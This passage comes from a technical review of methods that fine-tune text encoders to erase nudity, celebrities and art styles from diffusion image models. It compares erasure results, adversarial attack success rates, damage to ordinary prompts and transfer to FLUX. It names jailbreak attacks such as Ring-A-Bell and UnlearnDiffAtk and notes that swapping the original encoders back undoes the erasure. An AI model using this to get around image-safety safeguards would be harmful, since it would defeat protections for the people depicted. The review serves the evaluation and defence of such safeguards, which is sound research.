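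For example, NudeNet might detect an exposed belly in a picture of someone in a crop top with a confidence of 0.7 and, wrongly, an exposed breast with a confidence of 0.5. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses a threshold of 0.6, so it would count the picture as nudity because of the belly. Lee and colleagues' rules would also count it, but because of the breast detection. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because lower values produce many false alarms, so it would not count the picture.

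*VisualErase* (2026) relies less on NudeNet. It asks LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, two yes-or-no questions and flags an image only if both get a clear yes. It also requires either an even stronger yes about anatomy or a NudeNet confidence of at least 0.70. This should reduce false alarms, which are a particular problem with images from FLUX.

The prompts also differ. MMA has 1,000 prompts, so with one image per prompt, every rate would be a multiple of 0.1%. Safe-CLIP's rate of 21.21% isn't, so that test must have used a different number of images. The Ring-A-Bell rates are consistent with 107 prompts in the TEA study and 95 in the study by Lee and colleagues.

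The choice between v1.4 and v1.5 probably matters least. When Yousaf and colleagues tested SAGE on I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 15 body parts with v1.4 and 18 with v1.5.

None of these differences easily explains why ESD was more robust than UCE in Farashah and colleagues' test but far less robust in Lee and colleagues'. A lower threshold or a longer list of body parts would raise the rates for both methods. It seems more likely that the teams tested different versions of the erased models, such as ESD-x in one case and ESD-u in the other, or erased different lists of words.

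### Van Gogh: attacks and image distance

For artistic styles, the two main tests measure quite different things. Zhang and colleagues checked whether an attack could bring Van Gogh's style back. Ahn and Jung added a result for DES, trained for this purpose on 1,600 prompts about Van Gogh. Farashah and colleagues instead measured LPIPS, the perceptual distance between pictures from before and after erasure. All of these results are for v1.4:

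| Method | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | LPIPS, Van Gogh prompts | LPIPS, other artists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 96% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| ESD | 36% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| DES | 2% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| TEA | – | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

ESD, AdvUnlearn and TEA all scored a distance of 0.40 on Van Gogh prompts, but the attack brought the style back on 36% of prompts with ESD and only 2% with AdvUnlearn. Farashah and colleagues report no attack on TEA's Van Gogh encoder, so its robustness on styles is unknown.

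A large LPIPS distance doesn't prove that a style was erased, because LPIPS compares the features of two pictures location by location and doesn't identify styles. Suppose the original model generates a wheat field under a swirling sky, with a farmhouse on the left. A retrained model might generate the same kind of field and sky but place the farmhouse on the right and lower the horizon. Most locations would then differ, giving a large distance, although a viewer could still recognise Van Gogh's style. A model that produced noise would also get a large distance. LPIPS on ordinary prompts also can't show whether an attack would bring the style back.

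A small distance is more informative, since removing Van Gogh's brushwork and colours should change most of the picture. DES's distance of 0.16 therefore suggests that much of the style survived, but its ASR of 2% suggests that almost none did. The two teams may have tested different encoders, since Farashah and colleagues would have needed their own DES encoder for Van Gogh if they didn't have Ahn and Jung's.

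The last column of the table shows how much more each method changes the target artist's style than other artists' styles, so higher is better. TEA scores best, but UCE comes second even though the attack defeated it on 96% of prompts. TEA's lead also depends on the artist. For Kelly McKernan, the other artist in the study, TEA scored 0.16, behind GLoCE at 0.34, UCE at 0.22 and DES at 0.19.

### One, five and ten celebrities

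Farashah and colleagues also erased one, five or ten celebrities at once from v1.4. The single celebrity was Melania Trump, the five were actors and models including Adam Driver and Amber Heard, and the ten were those five plus five more people. For each setting, they generated 250 images of the erased people and 2,500 images of 100 other celebrities. They used a face-recognition program, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, to identify the person in each image. TEA used a separate discriminator for every erased celebrity.

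With TEA, the program recognised the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of images in all three settings. It recognised the 100 other celebrities in 89.7% of their images after one erasure, almost the same as with the original model (89.8%), but in 82.6% after ten. That drop means about 180 of the 2,500 images lost a recognisable likeness they should have kept. AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of the other celebrities than TEA in every setting.

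GLoCE had the opposite balance. It kept recognition of the others close to the original level, but the program still recognised the erased people in 5.2% of images after five and ten erasures. Farashah and colleagues combine the two goals in a harmonic mean. With E for the recognition rate of the erased people and S for that of the others,

$$H = \frac{2(1-E)\,S}{(1-E)+S}.$$

For ten celebrities, this gives about 0.90 for TEA and 0.92 for GLoCE. GLoCE reaches its score by adding a separate module to the denoiser for each person, each activating only for matching image features.

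A picture without a face also counts as a success, because the program can't recognise anyone in it. Farashah and colleagues therefore measured how many images of the erased people contained a face at all. They also attacked the models with ten people erased:

| Method | Images with a face | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | above 98% | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | above 98% | 38% | 14.0% |
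| TEA | at least 96.8% | 4% | 0.8% |
| DES | 75.2% (ten erased) | 6% | 1.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.8% (one erased), 82.8% (five erased) | 6% | 0.0% |
| ESD | 66.0% to 73.6% | 92% | 16.0% |

After AdvUnlearn erased Melania Trump, about 73 of the 250 images had no detectable face. The same problem inflated Clipout's results, although it is much milder here. TEA nearly always produced a face that the program didn't recognise as the erased person, which is much closer to the ideal of generating someone else.

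The encoder methods as a group resisted attack better. In tests on 50 images, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded twice against TEA (4%) and three times each against DES and AdvUnlearn (6%), a difference too small to rank them. GLoCE scored better on ordinary prompts but was much more vulnerable to the attack, which succeeded 19 times (38%).

Ten people is a small number for a company that receives removal requests from the public. Lee and colleagues report that when SPEED, a denoiser method, erased 50 celebrities, recognition was 3.46% for those 50 and 88.48% for the celebrities it was meant to keep. TEA's losses on other people were already growing with ten people erased, and Farashah and colleagues did not test it on more than ten.

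## What happens to unrelated prompts

All prompts pass through the same encoder weights, so training that moves the embedding of "a naked woman on a beach" can also move the embeddings of "a dog on a beach" and "a bowl of soup". How far a harmless prompt's embedding moves depends on how much the prompt's internal activations overlap with those of the erased prompts. Changes to the early layers are especially risky because many prompts share early-layer representations. Ahn and Jung describe the encoder's parameters as entangled for this reason.

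A preservation loss counteracts the problem, but it directly covers only the prompts in its training set. TEA's anchors are mostly captions about clothed women, and each of AdvUnlearn's retain prompts names a single object. Whether these encoders still handle a prompt like "three red apples beside a blue jug" has to be measured. Researchers have examined the embeddings, overall image scores and the details missing from individual images.

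### Captions can stay separable and still move

Farashah and colleagues ran their linear separability test for TEA at every layer of the encoder. A score of 2 means the classifier separates two groups of prompts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing.

In the original encoder, the classifier could separate concept prompts from their safe anchors at every layer. TEA lowered the score at every transformer layer, especially the last few, and DES lowered it less. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with concept prompts and unrelated COCO captions, and the score stayed close to 2 in all three encoders. They conclude that TEA aligned concept prompts with their anchors without collapsing the whole embedding space.

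The control rules out a total collapse, in which every prompt gets the same embedding, but it is weak evidence that the captions kept their own embeddings. Suppose four captions lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and all the concept prompts lie near −3. If training moves all four captions to 2.5, the classifier still separates the two groups perfectly, but the denoiser receives the same embedding for a caption about a bus as for one about a pizza. The groups also differ in subject matter, so even a badly damaged encoder might keep them apart.

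In *The Illusion of High Utility*, Yousaf and colleagues compared harmless prompts with one another instead. Their first measure is the spread of the embeddings z_i, scaled to length 1, around their mean z̄:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2.$$

Without the scaling, the four captions on the line have a spread of 1.25 before training and 0 afterwards. The second measure is the overlap between the lists of a prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training. It is the number of prompts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If a prompt keeps four of its five neighbours, the two lists contain six different prompts and the overlap is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. If it keeps three, the overlap is 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

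DES kept 80% of the original spread and had an average overlap of 0.52, compared with about 71% and 0.50 for AdvUnlearn. In a separate test on 400 harmless prompts, the rank correlation between distances in the original encoder and those in the DES encoder was only 0.34. So DES rearranged harmless prompts considerably, although its safe loss is meant to keep each one in place.

### FID and CLIP score in three studies

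Embeddings can change without affecting the picture, so image scores are a more direct test. The table gives FID and the change in CLIP score (×100) on COCO captions.

| Method | Farashah: FID | CLIP change | Ahn and Jung: FID | CLIP change | Yousaf: FID | CLIP change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0 | 16.57 | 0 | 17.23 | 0 |
| Safe-CLIP | 10.34 | −0.35 | 17.49 | −0.73 | 33.40 | −4.2 |
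| AdvUnlearn | 14.37 | −2.28 | 18.94 | −2.64 | 20.67 | −2.6 |
| DES | 14.08 | −0.97 | 15.44 | −0.94 | 16.23 | −1.0 |
| TEA | 13.96 | −0.73 | – | – | – | – |

The FID columns measure different things. Farashah and colleagues probably measured distance from the original model's own images. In the other two studies, the original model has an FID of about 17, which suggests they measured distance from real photographs. The difference matters for DES, whose images were slightly closer to photographs than the original model's were, but about as far from the original model's images as AdvUnlearn's were.

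The CLIP scores are more consistent. AdvUnlearn lost between 2.3 and 2.6 points in all three studies, and DES lost about one point. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, TEA scored 0.24 points higher than DES. That lead may be real, since two TEA runs with equivalent loss weights differed by only 0.05, but the FID gap of 0.12 is negligible. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, DES scored higher than TEA (32.12 against 31.13), and the original model scored 32.25. TEA also removed far more nudity from that model, so these scores do not compare the two encoders at equal erasure strength.

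Results for Safe-CLIP vary widely between studies. Yousaf and colleagues used the training settings from their own SafeR-CLIP work for Safe-CLIP, so they probably tested a different encoder from the one in the other studies.

### Bathrooms, checkered floors and second objects

FID does not use the prompt, and CLIP score reduces the match between prompt and picture to one number, so either can miss a lost detail. Ahn and Jung show that SalUn, which fine-tunes the denoiser, lost the black and white checkered floor on the same prompt where AdvUnlearn lost the bathroom. DES kept both, but one prompt is too few to compare the methods.

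TIFA is a benchmark that checks such details in bulk. It has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about them. For "a small blue book sitting on a large red book", a question might ask which book is on top. Yousaf and colleagues generated one image per prompt and had a vision-language model answer the questions. They also used GenEval, which checks short prompts for objects, colours and counts, and 100 long prompts from DPG-Bench, which average 66 words. All the results are for v1.4:

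| Encoder | TIFA | GenEval: one object | Colour | Count | Two objects | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 98.1 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 56.1 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 97.2 | 73.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 53.0 |
| DES | 71.6 | 96.6 | 68.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 44.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 34.0 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 76.6 | 50.8 | 21.3 | 9.3 | – |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 76.4 | 49.7 | 21.2 | 9.2 | – |

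AdvUnlearn drew single objects and their colours almost as well as the original model, but its score for two objects fell by about 40%. Its retain prompts are nearly identical to GenEval's single-object prompts, so the preservation loss seems to have protected the kind of prompt it covered and little else. More varied retain prompts, with several objects and some counting, would be easy to try.

The damage from DES was uneven too. Its TIFA score dropped from 84.1 to 71.1 on food prompts but hardly changed on spatial relations. CLIP score did not reflect this difference, staying at about 0.30 in every category.

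Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score create an "illusion of high utility". That's fair for DES, whose FID improved while its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. But FID, CLIP score and TIFA all rank the five retrained encoders in the table in the same order. The older scores therefore seem good enough for choosing between these encoders, but poor for judging how much an encoder has lost or which kinds of prompts it will handle worse. Only the older scores are available for TEA, so we don't know how well it handles counts and multiple objects.

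### Does the distorted geometry cause the missing details?

The TIFA categories in which DES lost more spread also lost more accuracy. The size of the accuracy drop had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. These correlations could arise simply because some categories received more collateral training than others.

SAGE provides better evidence because it changes the geometry deliberately, by adding two terms to DES's loss. One penalises any fall in spread below the original level, and the other preserves the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. The spread term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, the neighbour term alone to 76.0, and both together to 75.4. The average attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 1.0% and 1.7%.

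This makes it quite likely that the distortion caused most of DES's missing details. It doesn't show that contraction was the main problem, since the neighbour term had a larger effect on its own.

Preserving neighbourhoods can restore some of the erased concept, because harmless prompts are partly correlated with "nudity" in the original encoder. SAGE therefore adds the "nudity" vector to the new embeddings before it compares similarities. Without that step, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3% in a smaller test, and the Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded on 14.0% of its prompts.

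### SafeR-CLIP: move each prompt to the nearest safe one

SafeR-CLIP (2025) tries to limit the damage by changing where the encoder maps unsafe prompts. Yousaf and colleagues started from Safe-CLIP's loss of zero-shot accuracy. In a zero-shot test, CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name whose embedding best matches the picture's, without training on that set of classes. The original CLIP averaged 74.3% over 11 datasets, and Safe-CLIP averaged 52.2%.

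They blame the fixed pairs in Safe-CLIP's training data. For example, "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" is paired with a safe example of a cake next to some fruit. Pulling the first embedding all the way to the second distorts the space around both. Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss makes this worse because it can push the sentence away from safe photos that would match it better.

SafeR-CLIP makes three changes:

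1. It compares each unsafe sentence with all the safe captions, using the original encoder, and takes the most similar one as the new target. The gun sentence now moves towards "A kid sitting at a table with some food".
2. It replaces the contrastive redirection loss with one that has a single negative example, the unsafe picture made for that sentence.
3. It starts with pairs that are already similar and adds the harder ones in later passes.

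For the text encoder, the new loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(\tau_\theta(p_i^*),v_i^*)-\cos(\tau_\theta(p_i^*),\hat v_i)\big]\Big),$$

where v*_i is the original CLIP's embedding of the unsafe picture and v̂_i that of the nearest safe caption's photo. If the sentence has a similarity of 0.3 to the unsafe picture and 0.2 to the safe photo, the loss is 0.74. Swapping the two similarities lowers it to 0.64. Other photos in the batch have no effect. SafeR-CLIP also keeps a direct cosine loss towards the safe caption, as well as Safe-CLIP's preservation losses.

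Zero-shot accuracy recovered by 8.0 percentage points to 60.2%. Redirection also improved. On a new test set of 1,000 closely matched safe and unsafe pairs, unsafe sentences retrieved the right safe photo 79.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP.

Nearest targets, the idea the paper emphasizes most, contributed only 2.2 points of the 8.0-point accuracy gain. Yousaf and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured 56.4% with the new loss function, 58.6% after adding nearest targets and 60.2% after adding the gradual schedule. A different order might divide the gain differently. Fine-tuning CLIP on only the safe half of the data gave 67.3%, so about seven points of the original drop in accuracy were not caused by redirecting unsafe content.

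SafeR-CLIP's recovery in zero-shot classification barely improved the generated images. On I2P, the average share of unsafe images was 37.1% for the original model, 16.1% for Safe-CLIP and 16.0% for SafeR-CLIP. On 1,644 harmless prompts from PartiPrompts, the CLIP score rose from 0.231 with Safe-CLIP to 0.234 with SafeR-CLIP. The later TIFA and GenEval scores are almost the same for the two encoders. The images probably changed little because zero-shot classification compares CLIP's pooled text output with its image encoder's output, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses neither.

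### Nearest or farthest?

DES instead sends each unsafe prompt to a distant safe target. In the 2026 comparison, it easily beat SafeR-CLIP on both TIFA and ASR.

That can't settle the question, because the two methods also differed in almost everything else. SafeR-CLIP trained on 20 categories of unsafe content for well over 20,000 updates, whereas DES trained on sexual content for about 108 updates. DES also probably trains the token-level output. Any of these differences could matter more than the target.

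Ahn and Jung's ablation is a fairer test because it compared nearest and farthest targets within DES. The nearest targets preserved the CLIP score slightly better, but the farthest erased more, lowering ASR by about 16 points. Each team seems to be right about the advantage of its own choice.

Neither effect is very large, however, so the choice of target may matter less than either team suggests. Subtracting the nudity direction improved robustness far more than choosing a distant target did, and SAGE recovered most of the lost detail while keeping DES's distant targets.

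A decisive experiment would subtract the nudity direction from both the nearest and the farthest targets, then adjust the strength until both encoders had the same attack success rate (ASR). TIFA could then measure the damage to unrelated prompts at equal robustness.

### Swimwear, medicine and Botticelli

Most COCO captions and TIFA prompts have nothing to do with bare skin, so their average scores are weak evidence about harmless prompts close to the erased concept. Erasing celebrities has a similar problem, since likenesses of other celebrities got worse as more people were erased.

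Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured how close unsafe and harmless terms are in unmodified text encoders. They trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. It detected 94.5% of unsafe terms held out of training and wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms. It wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring topics, such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports.

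Park and colleagues then removed the main directions of the unsafe terms from every embedding by projection. The neighbouring topics changed more than the general ones and lost more of their nearest neighbours. Removing more directions increased the damage. Projection is cruder than retraining, which could in principle learn to treat "surgeon" and "stabbing" differently. Their results therefore suggest where to look for damage in an encoder fine-tuned to erase concepts, but don't measure how much there is.

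Some results hint that DES and AdvUnlearn impair harmless prompts for partly clothed people. DES did badly on two captions about shirtless men. In the I2P test by Ahn and Jung, detections of feet, bellies and armpits fell from 482 with the original model to 23 with AdvUnlearn and 15 with DES. A large fall was inevitable, because many of those body parts must have belonged to people who were otherwise naked. But a fall of 95% or more suggests that images made with these encoders show people very thoroughly covered or leave them out, which would make it hard to get a picture of a swimmer, for example.

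TEA may better preserve harmless prompts close to the erased concept, because its preservation loss directly covers some of the nearest ones. Its anchors include a woman wading in a lake in a swimsuit and a ballet dancer in a leotard. Farashah and colleagues don't report separate image scores for prompts like these.

A proper test would separate prompts whose correct picture contains nudity from those whose correct picture does not. For "a woman in a swimsuit at a public pool", which calls for no nudity, any loss of detail is damage. TIFA-style questions would work well for prompts like this, since they could check separately for the woman, the swimsuit and the pool. Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and a leaflet on breast examination do call for nudity. An encoder that removes it is doing what its developers trained it to do, and whether they should want that is a policy question. An average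 over both groups would mix damage with intended removal.

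## Using an erased encoder in other image models

Loading an erased encoder into a second image model is easy, but it only makes sense if that model's denoiser was trained on the output of the same original encoder. A matching architecture is not enough, because separately trained encoders can represent the same word differently. For example, if one encoder maps "cat" to (1, 0) and "dog" to (0, 1), and another maps them the other way round, a denoiser trained with the first would draw a dog when the second encoded "cat".

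Real encoders differ in less regular ways. Park and colleagues repeated their tests of unsafe and harmless terms on T5 and on a larger CLIP-style encoder, and found the same overall pattern as in v1.4's encoder but different values. They conclude that each encoder has its own geometry.

| Image model | Text encoders | What an erased v1 encoder can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | the only encoder |
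| Stable Diffusion v2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | nothing |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | one of two |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-XXL | one of three |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | one of two |

*PromptSafe* (2025) found a similar dependence on the encoder using a different technique, which learns a few extra input vectors to add to the prompt. Vectors trained with v1.4 also worked well in v1.5 but less well in v2 and XL.

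An erased CLIP encoder is less useful for newer models. Two open-weight models from the second half of 2025 can't use one, because Qwen-Image encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL and FLUX.2 encodes them with a Mistral model.

Developers could still apply methods such as TEA and DES to a new encoder, because their losses don't involve the denoiser. But training time rises steeply with the encoder's size. One pass over DES's training data took Ahn and Jung 45 seconds for v1's encoder, 320 seconds for ViT-bigG/14 and 160 minutes for T5-XXL, which was too large for their GPU setup, so they moved part of the work to the CPU.

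Sharing an encoder also doesn't guarantee that erasure will carry over, because each denoiser has its own probability of drawing nudity from a given embedding. If the erased encoder gives "naked woman" the embedding of "woman in a long dress", any denoiser trained with the original encoder should draw a dress. If it produces an unfamiliar embedding from which v1.4 draws an empty room, another denoiser might draw something else. Methods that move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards those of ordinary safe prompts should therefore transfer better than AdvUnlearn, which measures erasure through v1.4's denoiser.

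### Other versions of Stable Diffusion v1

Zhang and colleagues trained the AdvUnlearn encoder with Stable Diffusion v1.4 to erase nudity, then put it into three other models without further training. DreamShaper and Protogen are community versions of Stable Diffusion v1. The attack is UnlearnDiffAtk, and each cell gives the result with the model's own encoder, then with AdvUnlearn's.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
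|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% → 21.13% | 16.70 → 19.34 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% → 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% → 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.10% → 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

The encoder worked as well in v1.5 as in v1.4. In the community models, it cut successful attacks by only about a third on DreamShaper and by half on Protogen. FID also rose by about four points in both, compared with about two and a half in the official versions, although CLIP score fell slightly less. Zhang and colleagues rightly describe the encoder as still effective in the community models, but it offers little protection when an attack still works on 61% of prompts.

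One possible cause is that the makers of these models changed the denoiser, perhaps making it more likely to draw nudity from embeddings that were safe in v1.4. Another is that they also retrained the encoder, in which case the swap discards what that encoder had learned. For example, someone might have trained both networks to associate a made-up word with a drawing style. The replacement encoder treats the word as a few meaningless fragments, so typing it no longer produces the style. Images from ordinary prompts may also get worse, because the denoiser has adapted to the retrained encoder's slightly different vectors.

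Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the two models had retrained encoders. Putting the original v1 encoder into each model would help separate the causes, since erasure couldn't explain any resulting rise in FID. If retraining matters, one could add AdvUnlearn's weight changes to the model's own encoder instead of replacing it. That might keep both sets of changes, though they could interfere with each other.

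Lee and colleagues tested a case where this problem doesn't arise. They took a version of v1.5 whose U-Net had a LoRA update for better-looking pictures, and replaced its encoder with one from which HiRM-R had erased dogs. In the published examples, a picture of a dog in a park became one with the trees but no dog, and prompts for cats and lakes still worked. Diff-QuickFix also transferred well.

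The same LoRA worked less well with two methods that erase concepts in the denoiser. UCE changed the pose of a cat, and MACE removed the cat along with the dog. This is probably because the LoRA and these methods both change the U-Net, whereas with an encoder edit only the LoRA changes it. The evidence is sample pictures, with no success rates.

Erased encoders also work in image editing. Ahn and Jung put three of them into Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, which redraws a masked part of a picture according to a prompt. With a fixed list of MMA prompts, NudeNet flagged 55.74% of the results from the original encoder, 24.59% from Safe-CLIP, 19.67% from AdvUnlearn and 18.03% from DES. It also flagged 18.03% of the input pictures before editing, so DES added no nudity overall by this measure. The rates suggest a test set of only 61 pictures, in which case DES and AdvUnlearn would differ by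 one picture.

### Replacing only CLIP in FLUX

FLUX.1 takes a single pooled vector from its CLIP encoder and token-level output from its T5 encoder. Lee and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in FLUX.1-dev with one from HiRM-R and left T5 unchanged. The table compares the result with Diff-QuickFix, which they transferred in the same way, and with three methods that retrained the FLUX denoiser. Every column except the last gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity.

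| Method | What it changes | Ring-A-Bell, short | Ring-A-Bell, long | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | nothing | 88.42% | 87.37% | 25.40% | 4.49% | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 57.89% | 64.21% | 12.20% | 4.44% | 0.306 |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 37.89% | 44.21% | 9.70% | 3.23% | 0.308 |
| ESD | denoiser | 41.05% | 32.63% | 7.10% | 2.93% | 0.307 |
| EraseAnything | denoiser | 29.47% | 26.32% | 6.60% | 2.64% | 0.305 |
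| Ablating Concepts | denoiser | 11.58% | 6.32% | 3.20% | 1.83% | 0.302 |

HiRM-R cut the rate on short Ring-A-Bell prompts from 88.42% to 37.89%. In v1.4, the same method had reduced it to zero. The reduction is smaller here because T5 still passes the unchanged meaning of every word to the denoiser. It's surprising that changing one vector still removed over half of the nudity.

The effect of replacing CLIP probably depends on the type of prompt. Ring-A-Bell and MMA search for strings that CLIP places near nudity, and T5 may encode many of them poorly. The denoiser would then depend more on CLIP's vector, so replacing CLIP would have a large effect. T5 should encode the I2P prompts much better, because people wrote them. Consistent with this, HiRM-R removed about 60% of the nudity on MMA prompts but only 28% on I2P prompts, and the I2P figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

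To test how much any CLIP edit could achieve in FLUX, one could give CLIP an empty prompt, give T5 the full prompt, and count the images that still contain nudity. A change to CLIP alone is unlikely to do much better than removing its information altogether.

Diff-QuickFix did worse than HiRM-R on every set and hardly changed the I2P result. Lee and colleagues conclude that good transfer is a strength of HiRM in particular, not of CLIP edits in general. But Diff-QuickFix also removed less nudity in v1.4, so much of the gap may have existed before the transfer. HiRM also has the advantage of training the end-marker position, which Diff-QuickFix's formula leaves out and from which CLIP's pooled output is taken.

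The denoiser methods, which had the advantage of being trained on FLUX itself, mostly removed more nudity. Lee and colleagues point out that these methods often changed the background and composition in the sample pictures, while HiRM-R kept the original scene. Combining HiRM-R with denoiser erasure lowered most of the rates further.

### Moving both CLIP and T5

Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase nudity from the three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which cut the model's average attack success rate from 42.79% to 7.49%. They then replaced both text encoders in FLUX.1-dev with the erased CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5, without further training.

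Measured with NudeNet, the attack success rate fell sharply on two sets of prompts but only from 72.15% to 48.10% on Ring-A-Bell. The researchers looked at the images behind these detections and found clothed people whose shoulders, midriffs and upper chests NudeNet had flagged. They suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and realistic skin texture make such errors more likely than with v1.4.

They therefore ran LlavaGuard on the same images. LlavaGuard classifies the whole picture against a safety policy, so a bare shoulder alone does not get an image rated unsafe. They counted an image only if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe for sexual content or nudity.

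| Prompts | NudeNet, original FLUX | NudeNet, with TEA | LlavaGuard, original FLUX | LlavaGuard, with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

As measured by LlavaGuard, TEA removed nearly all the nudity on MMA and P4D prompts and about two thirds on Ring-A-Bell. The remaining nudity rate of 16.46% on Ring-A-Bell is a weakness.

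LlavaGuard may be too lenient, though. On the 1,000 MMA prompts with the original FLUX, NudeNet flagged 679 images and LlavaGuard 115, so NudeNet alone flagged at least 564. With TEA, NudeNet flagged 122 and LlavaGuard 3, a difference of 119. Changing the encoders thus removed most of NudeNet's extra detections, which would be odd if they were just errors caused by realistic skin. Either TEA makes the people in images show less skin in general, or some of the 564 images contained nudity that LlavaGuard missed. People would have to check a sample to find out.

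The choice of body parts counted as nudity may also matter. Lee and colleagues, who don't count bellies, feet or armpits, found nudity in only 25.40% of the original FLUX images on MMA prompts at the same threshold. Farashah and colleagues don't list the categories they count in their attack success rates. If they counted bellies, excluding that category would remove the midriff detections without a second detector.

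They also report no FID or CLIP score for TEA in FLUX, so the evidence that ordinary prompts still work consists of sample images.

### Two very different results for DES

Ahn and Jung trained DES separately on each of FLUX.1's encoders and reported an average attack success rate of 8.86%, which matches the rates in their table, although their abstract gives 9.47%. Farashah and colleagues reported 31.78% for DES in FLUX.1-dev and 24.51% for TEA. Both teams used NudeNet.

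Breaking the averages down shows where the disagreement lies:

| Prompts | DES paper | Reduction | TEA paper | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 36.40% → 6.60% | 82% | 67.90% → 13.00% | 81% |
| P4D | 63.24% → 9.56% | 85% | 58.68% → 16.53% | 72% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.79% → 11.21% | 87% | 72.15% → 65.82% | 9% |

(The DES average also includes SneakyPrompt, where its rate was 8.06%. Leaving that out would raise the average only to 9.12%.)

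The two studies' results agree closely on MMA after accounting for their different starting rates, and fairly well on P4D. Nearly all of the disagreement is on Ring-A-Bell.

The two papers evidently used different Ring-A-Bell prompts. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 107 prompts in the DES paper and 79 in the TEA paper's FLUX tests. The TEA paper's Stable Diffusion 3.5 results also fit a set of 79, and its published Ring-A-Bell examples for that model are readable sentences, such as one about a woman sunbathing topless, instead of the garbled strings common in attacks. DES did almost as badly on this set in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the rate fell only from 37.97% to 32.91%, so the failure is not specific to FLUX.

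Farashah and colleagues don't say which DES encoders they put into FLUX. They may have moved them from Stable Diffusion 3.5, as they did with TEA's. The move alone should matter little, because DES's losses use only the text encoder, and FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 share the two encoders involved. Training for either model with the same settings should therefore give much the same result.

The settings for T5 could matter more. At the speed Ahn and Jung report, the standard two passes take more than five hours on T5-XXL. If Farashah and colleagues trained T5 for less time, or with settings that changed it less, DES would still stop many garbled prompts through CLIP but fail on readable sentences whose meaning T5 encodes. That would match the pattern in the table, but there is no direct evidence that they trained T5 this way.

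False detections also make the comparison harder. On Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet flagged 52 of the 79 images (65.82%) with DES and 38 with TEA. LlavaGuard confirmed the equivalent of only 13 for TEA, and the researchers didn't run it on the DES images. Most of TEA's lead in the average comes from this set, since the two methods were within four percentage points of each other on MMA and P4D. Rating the DES images with LlavaGuard and testing DES's T5 encoder on its own would show how much of the 65.82% is a failure to erase.

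## What the unchanged denoiser can still produce

Fine-tuning the text encoder changes the embedding a prompt produces, but the denoiser still turns the original embeddings into the same pictures as before. Farashah and colleagues' bound for TEA therefore limits the risk only for prompts that pass through the retrained encoder.

The main objection to encoder methods is that they block the usual way to reach a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, make the general point that a concept's absence from test images doesn't show that the model has lost it. With an encoder method, the denoiser has lost nothing, because its weights are unchanged.

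### Hosted services and published weights

The usual reply is that an ability matters only if someone can use it. When a company runs the model on its own servers and users supply only text, every prompt passes through the erased encoder, so users can produce the concept only if some prompt still maps to the old embeddings or to others that produce it. How serious the objection is then depends on how many such prompts exist and how hard they are to find, which attack tests roughly measure. White-box attacks still find some, but they need the model's weights, which users of a hosted service don't have. Lee and colleagues accordingly intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls.

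If a model's weights are published, anyone can undo the erasure by putting back the original CLIP and T5 encoders, which are public. This restores the original model exactly, because nothing else has changed. An erased encoder can still keep people who download the model from generating nudity by accident, but it can't stop anyone who wants to generate it.

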